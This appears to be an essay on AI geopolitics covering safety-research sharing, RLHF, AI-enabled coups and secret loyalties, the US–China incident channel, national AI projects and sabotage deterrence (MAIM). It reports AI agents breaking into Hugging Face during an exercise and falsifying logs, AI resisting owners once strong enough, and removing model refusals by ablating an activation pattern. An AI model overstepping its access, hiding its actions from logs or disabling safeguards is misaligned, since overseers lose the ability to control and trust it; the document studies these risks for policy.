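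Whether an aligned system does what its operator wants depends on whom the developer aligned it with. A developer can train a model to refuse some of its operator's orders, and by Burden and colleagues' definition that model may be perfectly aligned with the developer or with the law. Some alignment research also deals with failures that an operator would hardly ever see. An AI might behave well for years and resist its owners only once it was strong enough to win. A commander who had received 10,000 good answers would call it reliable. If research exposed the problem, the system would be taken out of service, at least until someone repaired it.

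The conclusion also depends on who else has the research. A published method strengthens every country that has models to use it on, so the balance between them may hardly change. The argument is therefore strongest for methods that only one side has and that make models follow ordinary instructions more reliably.

### A safety method that made products usable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best historical example, because researchers concerned about AI safety helped develop it and companies then used it to make products. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, hoping to teach machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips.

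With a language model, the method works roughly like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person chooses the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
2. The developers train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the choices. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)). A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent.
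3. The developers adjust the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on human examples and ratings, and that people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. GPT-3 contained more knowledge but often continued the text of a request instead of carrying it out. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with human ratings.

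People in AI safety still disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI development. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, defended it in 2023. He thought it had only a small effect on the pace, because companies would have found other ways to make their models useful, such as training them on examples of good answers. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress more sudden when people found out. Critics on the LessWrong forum replied that ChatGPT had brought a lot of money and new competitors into AI, and that RLHF was a large part of what made ChatGPT work.

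Nobody can know how ChatGPT would have fared without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI had been selling programmers access to models trained this way since January 2022 without causing a similar sensation, so ChatGPT's free and simple chat page probably deserves much of the credit. But the same page running the original GPT-3 would have disappointed most visitors. RLHF seems to have been one of several things that ChatGPT needed, and other methods could have partly replaced it.

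RLHF gives some support to the argument for guarding safety research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that it is a safety technique that also improves performance. It also works with anyone's preferences. If army officers chose between a model's answers, the model would learn to give answers that officers like. But according to Bucknall and colleagues, users can still get around models' safeguards with cleverly worded requests, so RLHF has made models helpful more dependably than it has made them safe.

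### Obedience and benevolence

An obedient AI and a benevolent one behave almost identically in ordinary use, since most people ask for harmless things, but they behave differently when the person in charge wants something terrible. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the most serious case, in which one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

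Even dictators now need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their policies, and either group can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could remove this need. They identify three dangers. Leaders could replace their staff with AIs loyal only to them, someone could give an AI a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a few people could have sole access to the abilities needed for a coup.

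Replacing commanders with AI could make an illegal order much more likely to be carried out. In an invented example, a president needs twenty commanders to obey such an order, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is about 1 per cent. If copies of one AI model replace them, the copies will probably all make the same decision, so the chance is close to 80 per cent. Real officers watch each other and often change sides together, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but a plotter would still need to get only one model to comply, rather than twenty people.

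Such a coup would be a success under a narrow definition of alignment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argued that if AIs took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed that person power, an observer who learned of this would have to conclude that alignment was working. The commenter also thought that an attempted coup would make it easier for misaligned AIs to seize power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust them and could not easily use people to control them.

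Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AIs to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties and avoid giving a small group sole access to the strongest systems. These proposals complicate the case for guarding safety research. If a government keeps its best alignment methods and models among a few cleared officials, it protects that work from foreign spies, but fewer people can notice if one of those officials has made the AI personally loyal to that official.

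Countries that publish research on benevolence and guard research on obedience may still reveal how to make an AI obedient, because the technique may be the same. A rival would have little to gain militarily from an AI that refused unlawful orders, but a method that reliably taught an AI to uphold a constitution could probably also teach it to serve a dictator.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

The main argument for sharing safety research is that an accident in a rival's laboratory could harm everyone. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI that could copy itself across the internet, American hospitals would be as exposed as Chinese ones. An American method that helped the company prevent the accident would therefore protect Americans too.

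Sharing safety research with a rival is worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs any strength the rival gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing a method lowers the chance of a worldwide disaster at a rival's laboratory from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, but raises the chance that the rival comes to dominate the world from 20 per cent to 25 per cent. A government that thinks domination half as bad as the disaster should share, because the five-point rise in the risk of domination is only as bad as a 2.5-point rise in the risk of disaster, but a government that thinks them equally bad should not. As in the race models, hostility makes the more dangerous choice, here withholding the method, look better.

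The rival may also take more risks because its AI is safer. If the method makes each use of an AI 40 per cent less likely to cause an accident and the rival doubles its use of AI, the expected number of accidents rises by a fifth.

The best-known precedent involves the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, usually by requiring a code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Both countries saw that they would benefit from preventing an accidental nuclear war. The early locks were also simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive facts about their weapons.

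The United States therefore gave its enemy an idea and some basic designs, which was much less than a joint programme or access to American warheads. When China wanted help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, because officials feared that Chinese scientists would learn too much about American weapons from the technology. The precedent supports sharing a safety method that people can separate from the dangerous machine it protects. Many alignment methods are harder to separate, since developers apply them by training the model itself.

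The locks also gave the Soviet leaders firmer control over their own weapons, but did not make a missile less deadly when the order to fire it was genuine. American officials evidently thought that a hostile government in full control of its arsenal was less dangerous than one whose officers could fire without permission. The same reasoning could support helping a rival government to control its AIs, even if those AIs work for its army. But Davidson and colleagues' fear of coups is a reason for caution, because a government with perfectly obedient AIs may no longer need its people's cooperation.

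RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the precedent to China. RAND thinks the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, and that experts from both countries need to know each other before a crisis to cooperate during one. It warns that technical help could also advance Chinese AI, and considers it safer to cooperate on risk-management procedures and incident reporting.

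### Two kinds of openness

AI developers can share some kinds of information and withhold others. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. For example, a company could explain how it keeps its AI under control and what it wants the AI to do, but keep the program itself private.

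Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. He found the longer-term effects harder to judge, and they depended partly on whose welfare counts. Openness could bring powerful AI sooner, which matters a great deal to people who might otherwise die before benefiting from it. For someone who gives equal weight to all future generations, a few years' delay matters much less than whether AI arrives safely.

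He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good by either standard. He was less sure about openness on source code, science and possibly capabilities, because it could narrow the gap between competitors just as they were about to build advanced AI, leaving the winner little room for precautions.

RLHF does not fit this distinction neatly, because the published method was both a safety technique and a way to improve a product. Bostrom's categories are more useful for deciding which information about a method to publish than for classifying methods as safe or dangerous. For instance, a developer might publish evidence that a type of training fails under pressure but withhold the settings that make the training work well.

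### Research that rivals could do together

Bucknall and colleagues ask a more practical question: which technical work could hostile countries do together? They use four criteria, each of them a risk of cooperation:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It could help a rival catch up or pull further ahead.
- It could expose secrets about other important technologies, such as the defences of a power grid.
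- It could give a participant the chance to do harm, for instance by putting a hidden weakness (a backdoor) in shared software.

They then rate four areas of work. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers it runs on. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

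| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

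Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure, though they don't rule out any of the four. Protocols are the easiest because they mostly consist of common knowledge. The main danger is that governments and companies could use them to help their own industries, as they have sometimes done with international standards.

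Verification research is a good candidate for sharing because checking a known claim about a system need not improve the system. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model would not help anyone train a better one. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its chips and security. A country could also secretly build a backdoor into the checking device so it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

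Evaluations carry more risk because testers have to find out the most a model can do, and the techniques they use can also improve the model. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon also requires knowledge that governments keep secret. If countries share infrastructure, one of them could use computers meant for safety research to build something dangerous.

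The ratings are the judgment of Bucknall and colleagues and cover only risks, so they don't show which projects are most useful. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little new knowledge, and an agreement to test models before release does little good if nobody has a good test. Verification could achieve more, but much of it doesn't exist yet. According to the paper, methods for proving mathematically that an AI meets a specification are not ready for language models.

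### Verification, interpretability and refusal training

The same criteria can help sort particular methods. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests. Bucknall and colleagues do not rate either, so only the verification column below comes from their paper.

| Risk | Verification | Interpretability | Refusal training |
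|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI everywhere | Minimal | Moderate: engineers can use it to find out why a model performs badly | Minimal: it mainly stops a model from using abilities it has |
| Helps a rival | Minimal | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use it to improve its own models | Minimal to moderate: it makes products easier to sell, and censors can use it |
| Exposes secrets | Minimal to moderate | Minimal for public models, high for a company's private ones | Moderate: a detailed list of dangerous requests may teach the reader something |
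| Allows harm | Minimal to moderate | Moderate: it can show people how to remove safeguards | Minimal to moderate: people who know how a safeguard works can look for its weak points |

Verification is still the easiest kind of safety research to share. With refusal training, countries could share the general method and a broad list of what a model should refuse, but keep the detailed examples about weapons secret. They would not have to agree on everything a model should refuse. China and the United States disagree about which political questions a model should answer, but both want it to refuse a terrorist's request for help with a virus.

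Interpretability research is the hardest kind to decide whether to share. It may be the best way to find a secret loyalty, which an AI would not reveal in its ordinary answers, so every country has an interest in good interpretability tools. But Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that they could make open chat models stop refusing harmful requests by removing a single pattern from the models' internal activity. Researchers who learn how a safeguard works may also learn how to switch it off. As a reasonable compromise, rivals could work together on models that anyone can already download, which have no private weights to expose, and apply the results to their own models at home.

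### The US–China channel

The United States and China have begun with incident reports, which are among the protocols Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said then that the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. American and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

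At a White House summit later that month, the two presidents agreed to the dialogue and to a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry continued to call it AI. Its spokesman welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing the technology (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

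Recent accidents had shown why a channel might help. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an American attack.

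In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. The experts VOA interviewed expected the two countries to notify each other of incidents, but not to cooperate on technical work. In mid-November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor who asked whether the agreement would even define an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash.

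That month Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but The Straits Times quotes other remarks he made that month that match its account. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would go beyond incident reports into an area that Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier. General advice on organising tests would reveal little, but methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities could help a rival improve its own models.

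Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Two months after the announcement, these reports mention neither a working channel nor any warning sent through it, nor do they make clear whether officials held the separate round of talks planned for November.

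According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese state news agency reported Xi as saying, more generally, that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

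The understanding goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has said which actions are "major" or how it would check that the other was keeping its word. Goertzel raised the same problem with American officers in 2009. Joint research on verification might eventually give inspectors a way to check, and Bucknall and colleagues think it is one of the safest areas for rivals to work on together.

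## National AI projects and threats of sabotage, 2023 to 2026

The American officials who discussed AI accidents with China in 2026 also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Since 2024, several people inside and outside the US government had called for a national AI effort, some using the Manhattan Project as their model. Other writers warned that rivals would sabotage such an effort. One man on a mailing list had threatened to destroy an AI laboratory in 2000, and by 2025 a former chief executive of Google was co-writing advice to governments about such sabotage.

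### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published that June, he predicted that companies would build AGI by about 2027 and that the US government would take charge of the work in 2027 or 2028. He thought no government would leave superintelligence to a start-up, and compared doing so to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

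He expected the leading AI companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. The companies could remain private and work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The essay was a recommendation as well as a forecast, because he thought the alternatives were worse.

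Safety was one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a government project. He believed that AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China would soon steal the most important ones, and that only a government could stop Chinese spies. He also thought that a country in a close race would have no time for precautions, whereas one with a two-year lead could use some of that time to work on alignment. This is the old argument that a careful project should develop the technology first, applied to the United States. It depends on the government using its lead for safety, and Aschenbrenner could not guarantee that a president who had won such a lead would agree to give up part of it.

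### The commission's recommendation

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects American security. In its November 2024 annual report, the commission's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

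The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that requires manufacturers to fill certain government orders first. It did not specify an amount of funding. The commission can only advise, so its recommendations did not bind Congress or the president.

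The recommendation did not mention safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly to make time for precautions, but the commission treated getting AGI first as the goal. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the report gave little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. If he was right, the commission risked repeating the mistake of American analysts who overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s.

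### The Genesis Mission

A year later, on 24 November 2025, President Trump ordered a national AI programme for science. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that America was in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

Trump's order was quite different from what Aschenbrenner and the commission had proposed. It directed the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models for research in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and computer chips. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Riddle (2026) reported in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative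 aimed at advancing science* that one of the nearly 300 funded projects belongs to Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist who uses AI to design genomes.

An executive order binds government departments, but a president cannot use one to spend money that Congress has not approved. Trump's order names no sum and is "subject to the availability of appropriations". According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, about 15 agencies have since committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, some of it as computing time and access to their models. The total is perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money.

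The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office for 2027, and both chambers refused. In November 2026 a Senate committee proposed at most about $467.8 million for Genesis Mission work across three offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding". He still made awards, including $159 million in October for a second phase of projects, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

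The order requires the department to vet the platform's users, protect classified information and obey export controls, but it does not address AI safety or require checks on whether an AI that runs experiments might do something its operators did not intend. Its stated reasons are scientific discovery, national security, energy and American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, compared the mission to the expansion of public research that Vannevar Bush proposed after the Second World War. Patrick McCray, a historian of science, told Riddle that the present government puts much more emphasis on getting ahead, whereas President Roosevelt had also written to Bush about a war against disease.

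Genesis is therefore partly set up like a weapons programme, with central direction, a declared race, guarded data and help from laboratories that descend from the bomb project. But most of its listed subjects are civilian, and the armed forces are not waiting for any single product from it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in a social media post. He had recently ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name means little more than "AI task force", though it sounds military. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the Pentagon's technology chief, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence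 director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The force will not do AI research, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. No act of Congress created the force. Its powers come from the president and from a charter that POLITICO obtained, and the chief of staff can extend its term or transfer its work to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. Officials do not appear to have announced a budget for it.

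The force's charter emphasises safety more than the Genesis order does. It directs the force to recommend ways for the government and companies to prepare for AI threats, and requires a report covering civil liberties, cybersecurity and standards for advanced models. But the report must also cover the harm that too much regulation could do. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Scott Kupor, one of his deputies, said the goal was to keep winning and to do so responsibly, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

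So far the government has relied on promises from companies. Five days before the announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, hire outside auditors and have a board committee at each company review the results. The accord carries no penalties and does not require anyone to publish the audits, according to El Espectador's *Superinteligencia*. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines. Each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

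The Italian newspaper Il Giornale compared the force to the Manhattan Project because Trump had given a strategic technology to the security services and left Congress out. The comparison fairly describes who is in charge, but unlike Roosevelt's officials, who built the bomb, Clayton's are writing a report about machines that private companies build and own.

The state could still take a larger role in AI. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, whose aims include protecting American leadership in AI against misuse by foreign states, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take control of the most advanced AI, as they did with tanks and missiles, because they will not let private companies hold such power for long. He thinks this is inevitable and partly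 justified, but he wants to keep it from giving intelligence agencies and political appointees too much power.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman published *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) soon after the commission's report. They argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should conclude from them that racing is a mistake.

People who favour a race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. Coming second would be no disaster without that advantage, and there might be no rival to beat if the other side did not see what was at stake. Katzke and Futerman think three dangers follow from the two assumptions together.

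- **War.** A rational rival that expects to be at another state's mercy for ever has good reason to stop the project first, by force if it must. The more valuable the prize, the more risk the rival will accept to prevent the other side from winning it.
- **Loss of control.** A machine that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat its own makers if it pursued the wrong goal. A race leaves them less time to find out whether it would.
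- **The end of liberal democracy.** Whoever commands the machine could overpower courts, legislatures and voters as easily as foreign armies. A country that won the race to protect its freedom might lose it to its own leaders.

A state can benefit from winning only if it avoids all three dangers. If it had a 70 per cent chance of avoiding each one, given that it had avoided the others (an invented figure), its chance of avoiding all three would be only about 34 per cent, and it would still have to win the race.

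Katzke and Futerman also think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would most like both to hold back but will race if it expects the other to. They reject a common description of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 6 because of the dangers, both sides racing at 2, and holding back while the other side races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks there is a more than one in three chance that the other side will too. But if it values racing alone at 12, it should race even if it is certain the other side will hold back. The disagreement is therefore largely about how valuable winning would be.

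### The case for a lead

Supporters of an American lead can answer that restraint depends on inspections that do not exist. If neither country can see what the other is training, a promise to stop mostly restrains the side that keeps it. Kupor made a similar political argument in October, saying that if Americans slowed down, their adversaries would still go on. In the example above, a government that sees only a 10 per cent chance that the other side will hold back should race, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

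They can also argue that a large lead is the best way to get an agreement. Aschenbrenner thought that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for giving up the race. He thought China would have little to gain by refusing at that point, but would have a strong reason to try to catch up before then.

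States also do not always attack when the theory implies they should. The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb, with the help of stolen designs, rather than by going to war.

This is a serious answer to the claim that a race must lead to war, but it addresses the other two dangers less well. A two-year lead lowers the risk of losing control only if the leader slows down, and the leader will be under pressure not to, because officials who fear a rival are rarely sure how far behind it is. A lead over China also would not protect Americans from their own government. China would also have to trust the offer of non-interference that Aschenbrenner proposes when it could no longer enforce it.

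Katzke and Futerman's preferred outcome is achievable only if inspections are possible. If they are, the supporters' main objection to an agreement no longer holds.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that a huge secret effort would alarm China and invite an attack. They thought states would instead deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

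The name copies mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering an attack. MAIM's premises are different:

1. A state that built superintelligence alone might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would regard either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would act to prevent it.
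3. AI projects are easy to sabotage, because they need large data centres, a great deal of electricity and many employees.
4. A state that knows this will not make an open bid for dominance, because it expects the bid to fail.

Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this already described the position of the great powers, whether or not their governments had noticed. They set out a ladder of actions from the mildest to the most dangerous:

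1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage the project, for example by tampering with its training data or its chips.
3. The state openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. It bombs the data centres.
5. It threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI, as in an ordinary war.

They hoped that the lower rungs would be enough and thought that bombing was probably unnecessary.

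A threat of this kind can keep the peace only if the state making it can detect a dangerous project in time, stop it, and convince the other side beforehand that it would. The state also has to leave harmless projects alone, because a government whose data centres will be attacked whatever it does has no reason to show restraint.

Some of the advice in "Superintelligence Strategy" is meant to meet these conditions. The paper recommends that governments explain the escalation ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They should also prepare cyberattacks in advance and build their own data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. Finally, they should make their projects easier to observe, perhaps by using AI systems to inspect each other's data centres and report only whether anyone had broken the rules.

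The last two pieces of advice reverse the normal practice of a weapons programme, which is to hide its work and protect it. Under MAIM, a state is safer if its rival can see its most powerful computers and could destroy them. Aschenbrenner's secure site with its few hundred researchers would meet neither condition. RAND's highest security level would also be a problem, since it is meant to keep out the most capable states, and MAIM depends on those states being able to get in.

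### Detection, red lines and escalation

Several critics doubted that states could tell which rival AI projects were dangerous. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a breakthrough may come from a better method rather than a bigger data centre, and satellites cannot photograph a method. A state might then miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

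False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects and one of them is a bid for superintelligence. If a rival's spies had an 80 per cent chance of identifying the dangerous project and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others, fewer than a third of their alarms would be real.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that intelligence services could get into an AI project in many ways, including through its employees and their devices, and would not have to rely on counting chips. This is plausible for today's companies, which employ thousands of people and have trouble keeping secrets. It is less plausible for a small team at a guarded site, the kind of project that is most important to detect under MAIM.

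Another difficulty is deciding what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors were most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this might not be recognisable until it was too late to stop. He wanted governments to draw the line earlier, at something they could observe while they still had time to act.

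Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a threat can deter even when its limits are vague, and that governments can make them clearer by talking. This argument has some merit, since nuclear powers have never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. But a country knows whether it has invaded its neighbour, whereas companies hand over research to AI gradually, and their own managers might disagree about when people stopped being in charge. An earlier line would forbid much ordinary commercial work, and governments that expect to profit from that work would be slow to agree to it.

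The critics' most serious concern was that sabotage would lead to war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that MAIM is much less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a state is safest if it never attacks, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, in peacetime, based on an intelligence report, and the target may be in a nuclear-armed country.

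Hendrycks and Khoja replied mainly by pointing to the escalation ladder. A state that sees a dangerous project can begin with an attack that kills nobody, and rivals have tolerated such attacks before. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and no war followed. Hendrycks and Khoja also thought critics should compare MAIM with the alternatives, since an unrestrained race could lead to war as well and a verified treaty might take too long.

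Stuxnet is evidence that sabotage need not start a war, but it is weaker evidence that sabotage works, because Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. If milder forms of sabotage delay an AI project by only a few months, a state determined to stop it will have to use more severe attacks, and the Stuxnet precedent will no longer apply. Iran was also far weaker than its attackers, which may be why it retaliated so little.

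Accidents add to the danger. If runaway agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese AI company, Beijing might mistake this for the third rung of the ladder and respond with the fourth. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would matter even more between states that had adopted MAIM, because they would have to persuade each other that a real intrusion was an accident.

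### Yudkowsky's treaty

Two years before MAIM, Yudkowsky had also proposed attacks on data centres, for a different purpose. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in *Time* in March 2023, he called for a worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower that limit as methods improved.

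Yudkowsky proposed that states agree on the ban and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the participating states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such a breach.

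Both plans could end with bombs falling on a building full of computers, but under different rules.

| | Yudkowsky's ban (2023) | MAIM (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to attack | States that have signed a treaty | Each state for itself |
| What sets off an attack | A cluster larger than the treaty allows | A bid for dominance, or AI research without people |
| What the attacker may build | Nothing above the same limit | Its own advanced AI, short of such a bid |
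| The main fear | Any superintelligence will kill everyone | A rival will dominate, or will lose control |

The ban is easier to police than MAIM, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a rival's plans. It is also fairer in one respect, since the attackers would have given up what they forbade to others. But unlike MAIM, which needs only governments that fear each other, the ban needs an agreement among governments that were still competing in 2026.

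### When a rival would attack

A simple rule shows what part a project's good intentions play in all this. A rational rival sabotages the project if

p × L > C,

where p is the probability that the project will end in the rival's domination, L is how bad that would be, and C is the cost of acting, including the risk of retaliation.

For example, let L be 100, and suppose the rival loses 5 by launching a secret cyberattack and 40 by launching a missile strike. The rival thinks the project has a 50 per cent chance of building superintelligence. If it is 90 per cent sure that the builders would use the superintelligence to dominate others, p is 45 per cent and the expected loss is 45, which is more than it would lose by launching even a missile strike. If it thinks the chance that they would do so is only 4 per cent, p is 2 per cent and the expected loss is 2, which is less than it would lose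 by launching a cyberattack, so it leaves the project alone.

The rule also needs a term for the risk that the builders lose control of their machine. The table shows the rival's expected loss for three estimates of that risk, assuming the rival thinks loss of control would be as bad for it as domination. All the numbers are invented.

| Rival's estimate that the builders would seek domination | No risk of losing control | 5% risk | 20% risk |
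|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 25 | 26.3 | 30 |
| 90% | 45 | 45.3 | 46 |

The table is based on what the rival believes about the builders' intentions rather than their actual intentions, so a well-meaning team that cannot prove its good intentions may still end up in the bottom row. The rival also has to consider who will control the machine later. A well-meaning company may have to hand it over to a government, and that government may lose the next election.

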